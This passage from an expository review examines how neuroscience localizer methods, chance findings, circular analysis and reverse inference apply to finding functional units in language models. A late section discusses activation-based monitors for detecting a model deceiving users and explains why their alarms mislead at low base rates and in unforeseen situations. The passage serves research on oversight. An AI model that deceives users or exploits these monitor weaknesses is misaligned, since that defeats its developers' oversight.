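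For social reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from neuroscience. Ten of each are enough to find the theory of mind network in a person. In a model, a difference of one standard deviation gives a *t* of about 11 with 240 texts per condition, but only about 2.2 with ten. With so few stories, incidental details can also correlate with the conditions. The false-belief stories must include people who hold beliefs, while the control stories must include photographs, maps or signs, and the localizer could select a unit that responds to any of these words. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the small number of stories explains why the selected social units were scattered across the layers instead of clustering like the language units.

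In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the same kinds of contrast to larger models and called for broader materials. For reasoning, they suggest multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For social inference, they suggest adding a second contrast from brain imaging and keeping only the units that respond in both. The second contrast compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with versions that leave the pain out.

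### Choices with no counterpart in brain imaging

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a stronger response. Suppose a unit's activation averages −3 for non-words and +1 for sentences, with little variation. The unit appears to respond more strongly to sentences if they compare signed activations, but to non-words if they compare absolute values, which are 3 for non-words and 1 for sentences. The language localizer uses absolute values, so it would leave this unit out.

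Taking the absolute value of a unit's activation makes sense if distance from zero indicates how strongly the unit is engaged. This is roughly true of a neuron's firing rate, which cannot be negative. In a language model, however, the components that read the residual stream multiply each value by a weight, so +3 and −3 push the result in opposite directions, and taking absolute values discards that difference.

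The contrast also depends on which token positions researchers record. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for language but averaged over all tokens for reasoning and social inference. An average includes the activations at every mention of a photograph or a three-digit number, so differences in vocabulary directly affect the contrast. Activations at the last token also reflect the whole text, but they are mixed with information about what the model is about to write. Researchers using brain imaging have less choice about when to measure, because the blood response is slow and blends several seconds of activity.

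The set of coordinates is the hardest choice to justify. In a residual stream with only two units, suppose both average 2 for sentences and 0 for non-words, so they are equally selective. We can also describe the same states by the sum and the difference of the two values, each divided by √2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The sum averages about 2.8 for sentences and 0 for non-words, and the difference averages 0 for both, so now one unit is selective and the other is not. If we rewrite the model's weights and normalisation steps to match, it produces exactly the same text as before.

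The same is true with 4,096 units, so a list of the most selective units depends partly on which of many equivalent coordinate systems the researchers use. The standard coordinates are not completely arbitrary, since common training algorithms adjust each weight separately and can favour some directions over others. But functions are not guaranteed to line up with them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and note that other coordinates might reveal structure they missed.

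An MLP neuron is a better-defined object than a single number in the residual stream. The model applies an activation function to each neuron's value separately, and rotating the values before this step would change the result, so the architecture fixes these coordinates, apart from their order and sometimes their scale. A single neuron may still take part in many functions.

Researchers also rank units in different ways. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) selects the top 5% of units within each module, so every module contributes. Other studies rank units by their estimated influence on the output instead of their contrast between conditions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, looked for units specific to English or Chinese and concluded that the measure of importance affects which language appears localised and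 how cleanly.

### Matched pairs and additional controls

One remedy is to make the two conditions differ as little as possible. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues built such minimal pairs for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, which have the same length and format but different answers. In a social pair, Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so the results could not be due to a difference between correct and incorrect answers.

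Han and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by both selectivity and importance. They multiplied each neuron's change in activation between the two versions by an estimate of how much the output depends on that neuron, so a neuron that changes without affecting the answer ranks low.

Han and colleagues also considered whether tasks in one domain might share neurons merely because they share vocabulary, since social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials. GPT-2 represents such word meanings but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. The same analysis of GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those kinds from each other. GPT-2 is much weaker in every respect, so this comparison is only suggestive. In a more direct test, they controlled for the similarity in meaning between prompts and found that the overlap in neurons still carried information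 about the domains.

However, closely matching the two conditions changes what the contrast isolates. A neuron that contributes equally to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 cancels out, even if it is necessary for every sum, leaving only what distinguishes one answer from the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, since grammar involves more than detecting violations.

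Minimal pairs can also differ in unintended ways, since an ungrammatical sentence is usually less predictable than its partner. To see whether their agreement units responded to other anomalies, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by about 13%. Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, and the researchers conclude that the agreement units capture mainly syntax. But agreement units overlapped by only 6% to 8% with units for other points of grammar, less than with the substitution units, so the agreement units may partly track which words appear or how surprising those words are.

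Additional control conditions also help, since each one can rule out a different explanation for a response. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the classic example of Kanwisher's work on faces, which used several controls to show that a response was specific to faces. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, showed that in a factorial design, a conjunction analysis reveals the activation common to several comparisons, while the interactions reveal effects specific to one task.

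### The conjunctive localizer

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, brought conjunctions to language models. They built four sets of stories, called suites, from experiments that had found the theory of mind network in people:

| Suite | Target conditions | Control conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | False photographs; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; hidden mechanical causes |
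| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | What a player in a money game believes | How the same game turns out |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly harming someone else | Accidentally harming oneself |

Their simple localizer pools all the targets and all the controls in a suite and computes one *t* per unit. The conjunctive version compares every target condition with every control condition separately and gives the unit the lowest of these *t* values. LatentBeliefs has two targets and four controls, so there are eight comparisons. A unit that responds to any mention of people might have a high *t* against descriptions of things but a *t* near zero against descriptions of people. It could still score well in the pooled test, but the conjunctive version would exclude it because its lowest *t* is near zero.

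Both versions keep only units whose value is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, up to 1% of the model. When few units qualify, this rule selects fewer than a fixed quota would, as often happened with a conjunctive localizer that combined LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent.

A unit is supposed to pass every comparison, but Tsvilodub and colleagues rank units by the absolute size of the selected *t*, which can favor a unit that fails one. A unit with values of 3, 4 and 5 gets a 3. A unit with values of 6, 2 and −5 gets a −5, which counts as 5 in the ranking. Unless the significance test excludes negative values, the second unit ranks higher even though it responded more strongly to a control than to a target.

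The published stories are few, and models may have seen them in training, so the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new ones for each of the 14 conditions. For most conditions, they gave GPT-5 five original examples and asked for twenty more. For GameBeliefs, GPT-5 wrote a second question about each existing story. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and he rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he ends up with. Because both questions are about the same story, this target and control are the most closely matched in the four suites, although the wording of the questions still differs.

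Every item ends with a question and answer options, and the researchers recorded block outputs at the last token before the answer. To check the new stories, they converted them and the originals into sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and reduced these to two dimensions. New and original stories mostly mixed when plotted. The clear exception was descriptions of people. The originals described only appearance, while GPT-5 had added other characteristics such as habits.

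This check would catch stories that had drifted far from the originals. But it only compares new stories with old ones within each condition, so it does not test whether targets and controls match each other, and a mismatch between them could introduce confounds. Tsvilodub and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has validated the new stories with brain imaging.

The simple localizers and the stricter conjunctive ones shared about half of their units for LatentBeliefs and two thirds for CommunicativeIntent, and ablating either version's units had similar effects. The conjunctive units were less reliable, though. When Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly selected units on 90% of the stories and tested them on the rest, units from the simple localizers distinguished targets from controls in at least eight of ten rounds, compared with five to seven for the conjunctive ones. This may be partly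 because each separate comparison uses fewer stories than the pooled test, and an unlucky result in any one of them can change a unit's score.

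## Chance findings and circular analysis

Vocabulary and story content can create differences between conditions that are real but misleading. Differences can also arise by chance. A unit may happen to respond slightly more strongly to 240 particular sentences than to 240 particular strings of non-words, yet show no such preference with other texts. In a search through 131,072 units, this can happen thousands of times. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, because analysing a brain scan also means testing many places at once.

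### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon to show how chance can produce an apparent brain response. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions, as they would a human participant. When they analysed the scan without correcting for the number of tests, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the photographs.

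A *p* value below 0.05 means that a difference at least this large would occur less than one time in 20 if there were no real effect. That is a reasonable standard for a single comparison, but a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 6,500 would pass by chance even if none had a real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, about 130 would still pass.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 130,000 voxels then needs a *p* value below about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan below 5%. Such a strict threshold also hides many real effects, so researchers often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that the salmon's active regions disappeared in a reanalysis that guarded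 against chance findings.

Bennett told Live Science that the poster was for "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". The 49% that Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher counted in 2006 suggests that this minority was large. Kanwisher told Science News that many published findings in the field were unlikely to replicate. The salmon study appeared in a journal in 2010 and won an Ig Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

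### What a top 1% contains when there is nothing to find

A correction for multiple comparisons can find nothing, as it did for the salmon, but a rule that keeps the top 1% of units always selects some. The selectivity index that AlKhamissi and colleagues computed for each layer controls the false discovery rate, so in a model of pure noise it would usually be zero, while the "language network" would still be its usual size.

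In a model with 131,072 independent units, none of which distinguishes sentences from non-words, the *t* values would scatter around zero. About 6,550 units would have a *p* value below 0.05, roughly half of them with a stronger response to sentences. The top 1%, or 1,310 units, would all have a *t* above about 2.3, with an average of about 2.7 and a maximum of around 4.5. Each would look statistically significant if tested alone, but probably none would pass a Bonferroni correction, which requires a *t* of just over 5. With new sentences and non-words, the average *t* of the same 1,310 units would fall to about zero.

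The number of texts affects how impressive the noise looks. With the language localizer's 240 texts per condition and the social localizer's ten, the top 1% of a model made of noise would look like this:

| | 240 texts per condition | 10 texts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest *t* in the top 1% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average *t* | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average difference, in standard deviations | 0.24 | 1.35 |
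| Average difference on new texts | 0 | 0 |

With ten stories per condition, units that don't actually respond differently to the two conditions can by chance show an effect size well above 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect.

Real models contain genuine differences as well as noise, and luck then inflates the selected units' preference without creating all of it. If the true differences and the noise both follow a normal distribution, the share of the apparent preference that remains on new texts is

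share kept = v / (v + 2/n)

where v is the variance of the true differences across units, measured in standard deviations of the response, and n is the number of texts per condition. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, so v is 0.25. With 240 texts, the selected units keep about 97% of their apparent preference. With ten, they keep about 56%. Chance is therefore a minor worry for the language localizer and a serious one for the social localizer, at least if units differ by amounts of this order.

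The residual stream repeats values across layers, so false positives in a real model also tend to occur in groups, although their expected number stays the same. If one value in an early layer is high by chance, a dozen near-copies of it may also land in the top 1%, which could easily look like an organised cluster.

### Circular analysis and the "voodoo correlations"

If a researcher selects the 1,310 noise units and then measures their preference for sentences in the same recordings, she will find a clear preference even though none exists. Neuroscientists call this use of the same data for both selection and measurement circular analysis, or double dipping.

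*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from recordings of neurons. An intervention leaves the average firing rate of a population unchanged. The researchers then split the neurons by how much they fired beforehand, and find that the less active ones now fire more and the more active ones fire less. This would happen even without an intervention. Firing rates fluctuate, so a group chosen for its low readings includes many neurons that happened to be at a low point, and most of those will fire more when measured again.

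Kriegeskorte and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health popularized the term "circular analysis" in 2009. According to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*, the institute found that almost half of the neuroimaging studies in well-known journals contained unintentional biases that could distort their conclusions.

A more heated dispute began the same year, when Vul, Harris, Winkielman and Pashler criticised what they had first called "voodoo correlations" in social neuroscience. Many studies had reported remarkably high correlations between people's brain activity and their emotions or personality. The researchers had often searched the whole brain for voxels that correlated with a questionnaire score, then reported the correlation in only those voxels. In a study of 16 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to reach a *p* value below 0.001, so every voxel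 that passes will show at least that correlation, however weak the true relationship is. *The Failure of Blobology*, a polemic against brain imaging, mentions that one of the oddities Vul had noticed was a high correlation between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room.

Some of the criticised researchers replied that they had corrected for multiple comparisons, so their results were unlikely to be due to chance. They also said they had wanted to find where in the brain a relationship existed, not to estimate its strength. Both replies have merit, but neither makes the published correlations reliable estimates of that strength. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the threshold, which inflates the correlations that pass it even more.

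Circularity is often accidental. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they lose track of which came first. People who study language models are probably more tempted to do this, since they can change the layer, the token position or the number of units and get a new result within minutes.

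Selecting units on one set of texts and testing them on another, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for their response profiles, removes the inflation because chance differences do not carry over to new texts. It does not remove confounds. If a unit responds to common whole-word tokens and has a *t* of 11 on the first set of sentences and non-words, it will have a *t* of about 11 on a second set made in the same way. Held-out data can therefore show that a preference is reliable, but researchers need different conditions, such as scrambled sentences or code, to find out what the preference is for.

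### Selectivity on held-out data

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* gives an example of how much measured selectivity can drop on held-out data. The researchers looked for MLP neurons selective for single concepts, such as Paris or Einstein, and measured selectivity as *d*′, the difference between a neuron's average responses to two kinds of input, in standard deviations. In a model they describe as representative, *d*′ fell by about two thirds, from about 6 on the data used for selection to about 2 on held-out data, although they call the drop roughly a halving.

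If responses are normally distributed, the best cut-off would misclassify about one text in 700 at a *d*′ of 6 and about one in six at a *d*′ of 2. Several concepts scored even lower, below the selectivity measured for pseudo-concepts, which correspond to no real concept and so serve as a null model. The same study used only about three to eight sentences per concept to build its directions for steering models. If the neuron analysis used similarly few, a large drop is to be expected.

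The same researchers' work on numbers shows a bias that held-out data cannot correct. They gave the models the sentence "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded each neuron's activity at the number. Biologists have found neurons that respond most to one preferred number and less to those on either side, which gives a bell-shaped curve. Other neurons might be monotonic, with activity that steadily rises or falls as the number grows.

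A natural way to find number neurons is to rank neurons by their correlation with *n*. The researchers did this on some of the numbers and tested the top-ranked neuron on the rest. Its held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in all 17 models. None of the top-ranked neurons had a bell-shaped response curve, but the ranking was unlikely to find any that did, because a symmetrical curve that peaks in the middle of the range rises as much as it falls and so has zero correlation with *n*.

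The researchers then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can bend, predicted their response to held-out numbers. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve fitted clearly better than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. With this ranking, up to 43% of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped. They were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and rare or absent among the top 30 in the Qwen models. The exact percentages depend on the cut-offs, but the first method found no bell-shaped neurons because of how the method worked.

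A neuron that detects particular digits could also have a bell-shaped response curve, so the researchers compared each neuron's responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). In Llama, Phi and Mistral, the two curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average for the neurons with bell-shaped curves, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The neurons with bell-shaped curves apparently respond partly to the size of the number, whatever its written form.

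The language localizer similarly misses units that distinguish the conditions only by the sign of their activation, and adding new texts would not reveal them.

### Split halves and shuffled labels

Another way to check whether a selection is due to chance is to run the localizer twice on separate data and count how many units appear in both selections. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for BLiMP's 67 points of grammar. They split the 1,000 sentence pairs for each point in half and selected the top 1% of units on each half. Averaged across seven models, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the point of grammar.

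In a model with 131,072 units, two random selections of 1,310 would share about 13. An overlap of 63% is about 825 shared units, and 95% is about 1,250. Noise cannot explain overlaps this large, so the units found for a given point of grammar do differ reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of that type.

In a control with shuffled labels, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them as "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer on two separate sets of 250 of these false pairs. The overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance. They conclude that trivial factors, such as the templates used to generate BLiMP's sentences or outlier units with unusually large activations, cannot explain the consistency they found.

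The control does not support this much. If the labels are random, no unit has a systematic difference between conditions, so two separate samples will agree only by chance. The overlap with random labels would be about 1% even if the real contrast selected only outliers or units that respond to quirks of the templates. The result does show that the procedure creates no agreement by itself. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran a better check on the templates. For two areas of grammar, they compared the units located using BLiMP with units located using other collections of sentences, and again found significant overlap.

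High overlap is also weak evidence of how much a unit matters. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the localizer selected units for a point of grammar and how much accuracy fell when they ablated those units.

### Random networks as a null model

Shuffling the labels tests only whether a model's activity is related to the conditions. To test whether the model learned that relationship, researchers can run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights.

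Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) start *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with an example of this kind. They replaced all the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over all the tokens in each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

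In both the salmon and the random network, a standard analysis found something in a system that could not have the ability in question. But the salmon's response was noise and disappeared with a correction, whereas the random network's probably would not. A random network still gives every token its own vector, so a sentence containing "wonderful" produces a different average from one containing "dreadful", and a probe can learn which is which. The probe uses real information, but that information comes from the words rather than from anything the network has learned about them.

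Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. A researcher first computes some measure of success on the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe. She then randomises the network B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks in each experiment. The smallest possible *p* value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach significance. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 random networks.

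The test removed many apparent findings. When the sentiment experiment was enlarged to 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. This is weak evidence that BERT's training contributed nothing, because there were so few random networks and the later layers showed a growing advantage over them. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant.

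In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's representation of their names. This time they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but by the final layers, predictions from the trained model were clearly better than those from the randomised ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports a similar map in all 17 of its models, which disappears when the labels are shuffled. This control rules out chance but does not show how much of the map comes from the embeddings alone.

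Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". The comparison is still useful for localizers, because even an untrained network receives different tokens for sentences and non-words, and so may respond differently to them.

### What localizers find in untrained transformers

In a 2024 study, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language localizer on untrained transformers. The units it selected in the small attention network with random weights had a brain-like response profile, and those in an untrained GPT2-XL had a similar one. Units drawn at random from the same networks did not. The researchers measured the profiles on sentences and non-words separate from those used to select the units, and averaged over five sets of random weights, so neither circular analysis nor one unusual set of weights can explain the results.

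The brain-like profile depended on the tokenizer splitting invented words into fragments. It disappeared when AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each word a single token instead. This makes sense if an untrained network has no other way to tell real words from invented ones. With single tokens, its selected units would then be much like the noise units in the imaginary model, with a preference that does not extend to new texts.

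Familiar tokens could also explain part of the ordering of the four conditions, since jabberwocky keeps a few tokens such as "after" and "the", while strings of non-words have hardly any. They cannot explain why scrambled sentences produce a weaker response than intact ones. One possible explanation for that difference is that recording at the last token gives extra weight to whichever word comes last.

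In GPT2-XL, training reduced the number of selected units needed to show the brain-like profile from a large number to as few as 16. Most of the 4,096 units selected in the trained GPT2-XL and LLaMA-2-7B were in the last layers, while those selected in the untrained versions were scattered through the network with little apparent structure.

The untrained units were also somewhat useful for predicting text. AlKhamissi and colleagues froze the small random network, fed its selected units into a single transformer layer, and trained only that layer. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 22 with the selected units, 30 with the random network's final output, and 60 with the token vectors alone. They did not compare the selected units with randomly chosen ones in this experiment, so the gain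 may come partly from combining several stages of the network.

The localizer selects units that respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words, and an untrained network contains such units even though it knows no language. Finding a "language network" there therefore does not show that the localizer is broken, and AlKhamissi and colleagues treat the result as a discovery about what the tokenizer and attention supply without training. But the result does mean that finding selective units is not, by itself, evidence of learning.

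Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many studies present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test it against a benchmark model that includes what researchers already know. He estimates that this broader kind of circularity has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. For a language localizer, the obvious benchmark is an untrained copy of the same model with the same tokenizer. For their ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the selected units with random units from the same trained model. This comparison shows that the selected units are unusual within that model, but not how much of their selectivity comes from training. Compared with untrained copies, the most interesting facts about the trained GPT2-XL are that so few units are enough to show the profile and that the selected units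 are concentrated in the last layers, because neither is true of the untrained copies.

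## Reverse inference from active units to a mental process

Suppose a localizer has found units that respond more strongly to one condition than to another, on new texts as well as old ones. A researcher might then conclude, whenever those units become active, that the model is reasoning or working out what somebody believes. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for trying to identify a process from activity in this way. A localizer experiment works in the opposite direction, starting with a process and finding the activity it causes.

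### Poldrack's argument

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of such reasoning in brain imaging and broke it down into three steps:

1. Area Z was active when people in this study did task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X when they do task A.

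In one of Poldrack's examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish a partner who had cheated them. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, became active when they did. The striatum also responds to rewards, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a cruder case from a 2007 newspaper article. Voters who disliked the politician John Edwards showed activity in the insula when they saw his picture, and the article took this as evidence of disgust.

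Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Rain makes the street wet, but so can somebody washing a car, so a wet street does not prove that it rained. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only during process X, but a localizer compares only two conditions, so it cannot establish that.

Scientists often reason from an observation to its most plausible cause, and Poldrack accepts reverse inference of this kind as a way of finding hypotheses. He also admits that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explains unexpected activity this way. He asks how much such an observation should change anyone's mind, which is a question about probability.

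### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that people are using process X, given that area Z is active:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the brain. P(Z | X) is the hit rate, how often the area is active when the process is under way. P(Z | not X) is the false-alarm rate, how often the area is active without the process. The result is the posterior.

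If a process has a prior probability of 10%, and the area is active in 80% of cases with the process and 30% of cases without it, the posterior probability given activity is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. The process is still probably absent, even though the area usually responds to it. If the area were active in only 5% of cases without the process, the posterior would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

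The Bayes factor is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. It is 2.7 in the first case and 16 in the second. By convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong.

Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the area and counted how many comparisons had found activity inside it:

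| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19% | 8% |

The Bayes factor is about 2.3. Someone who thought a task was equally likely to involve language or not should be 69% confident that it did after seeing activity in the cube. But only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language, and using that as the prior gives a posterior of 45%. This means that activity in one of the best-known language regions was more likely to come from a comparison that didn't involve language.

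Activation in a smaller region was also stronger evidence of the mental process, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so it mixes tissue with different functions. Regions that a localizer finds in each person separately should give stronger evidence, although how much stronger could not be measured with BrainMap.

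### When the inference is sound

A researcher can strengthen a reverse inference by finding a more selective area or by choosing a task that probably involves the process anyway. Other evidence can also raise the prior probability that the process is involved. In Poldrack's example, Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from brain activity during moral dilemmas. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone to their death than to reject it, as one would expect if approving meant overcoming an emotional response.

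Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defended the method by restricting it to a known task. An area may respond to a dozen processes across all of psychology but to only one of them during, say, a reading task, so the false-alarm rate within that task can be low even if the overall rate is high. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but objected to Hutzler's title. He wrote that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious, but that researchers mostly use it when they do not know what to expect, and rarely have data from a very similar task. Both seem right. Hutzler shows that the inference can work, but the conditions he needs are uncommon.

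Large databases were supposed to supply the missing rates. Neurosynth, the best known of them, automatically links words in published imaging papers to the brain locations those papers report. Lieberman and Eisenberger used it in 2015 to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain, is selective for pain. Their evidence was a high *z* score, which measures how confidently one can conclude that some association exists.

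Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected in *Still not selective* that a high *z* score is compatible with a posterior of 95% or 25%. The word "pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that prior, the highest posterior for pain anywhere in the brain is only 15% to 20%, in the posterior insula. Most of the anterior cingulate stays below 10%. A study that reports activity there is more likely to concern movement than pain, even though the *z* scores for movement are mostly lower, because the word "motor" occurs in about 18% of studies.

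Yarkoni then recalculated the map for pain with a prior of 50%. The posteriors rose to between 70% and 90%, although the brain data were the same. Neither prior is obviously correct, since the share of papers that mention pain reflects what researchers choose to study. He concluded, "No priors, no reverse inference." Researchers later classified the studies in the same database by hand and also found little selectivity. According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, when the anterior cingulate was active, the probability that a study involved pain was 12%, compared with 19% for attention and 12% each for emotion and memory.

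Other researchers train classifiers to recognise a process from the pattern of activity across the brain, which they call decoding. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* presents this as a possible basis for reverse inference, because an ordinary contrast gives no evidence that activity is specific to one process. A whole pattern can be more selective than one area, but a classifier learns only from the conditions in its training data, and a pattern typical of anxiety may also occur in a state missing from that data.

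The *t* values from language-model localizers have the same weakness as Neurosynth's *z* scores. With 240 texts per condition, a *t* of 11 corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. If the responses are normally distributed and we call a unit "active" when its response is above the midpoint between the two averages, it is active for 69% of sentences and 31% of non-words. The Bayes factor is 2.2, almost the same as for Broca's area. Many units together can provide much stronger evidence if their errors are not all the same.

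### Monitors that read a model's activity

Reverse inference has a practical use in AI safety. A company may want to know whether its model is deceiving a user, which the model's written reasoning may not reveal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internal activity. It already runs some in production, built on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Concluding from these tools' output that a model is deceiving someone is a reverse inference, even though the tools are not localizers.

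A hypothetical monitor watches a set of "deception units" and raises an alarm for 80% of deceptive responses and 5% of honest ones. Researchers first test it on equal numbers of each, which has the same effect as Yarkoni's 50% prior, and 94% of its alarms are correct. They then run it on 100,000 ordinary responses, of which 100 (0.1%) are deceptive. The monitor catches 80 of these but also flags 4,995 honest responses, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, even though the model and the monitor are unchanged.

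For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat each alarm from the original monitor as a detected lie, but the monitor could still narrow a search for deceptive responses. Someone using it would have to check about 5,000 responses instead of 100,000 and would find most of the deceptive ones.

Researchers who study language models can run a monitor on millions of ordinary texts and measure how often it responds. This gives them a large advantage over neuroscientists, whose databases contain only the experiments that someone chose to run and publish. The prior probability of deception is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often a deployed model deceives people, and the rate may differ between models and uses.

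It can also be unclear what the units detect. Méloux and colleagues list reverse inference among the problems that interpretability research should learn from, and they point out that a probe can find information that a model has encoded but does not use. Units that distinguish deceptive from honest stories might respond to deception as a topic, so they could become active while the model honestly summarizes a spy novel. To test this, researchers would need many control texts that mention deception but involve no deception by the model.

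Hutzler's defence suggests using a monitor in one well-understood setting, such as a coding assistant, and measuring its hit and false-alarm rates there. But Poldrack's reply also applies, because a safety monitor is most valuable when a model does something its developers did not expect, which is when they are least likely to have measured those rates.

### Naming units after brain networks

Naming units can also introduce a reverse inference. The false-belief contrast locates the theory of mind network in people, so it seems natural to call the units it selects in a language model "theory of mind units". That name implies that the units help the model reason about beliefs.

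This argument needs the extra assumption that the contrast isolates the same process in a model as in a person. In people, the name "language network" is also supported by comparisons with other tasks and by evidence from patients, none of which carries over to a list of units in a model. Units selected by a mathematics contrast can even affect social tasks. Describing units as "selected by the false-belief contrast" would be clumsier but safer than naming them after a mental process.

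In addition to the contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language-selective units predict activity in the human language network better than random units do. Whether this justifies naming the units after language depends on which properties let units predict brain activity.

### What drives brain-prediction scores

Researchers often call the accuracy of such predictions a model's brain score. In a 2021 study of 43 models, Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-XL had the highest brain score, and that in one dataset it accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word.

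*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the three datasets from that study, concentrating on the recordings by Pereira and colleagues, which AlKhamissi and colleagues also used. Earlier researchers had divided the sentences at random between training and test data, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Because brain activity changes slowly, neighbouring sentences have similar recordings whatever they mean. To show how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language and only gave each passage its own smooth signal. With the random division, it predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL.

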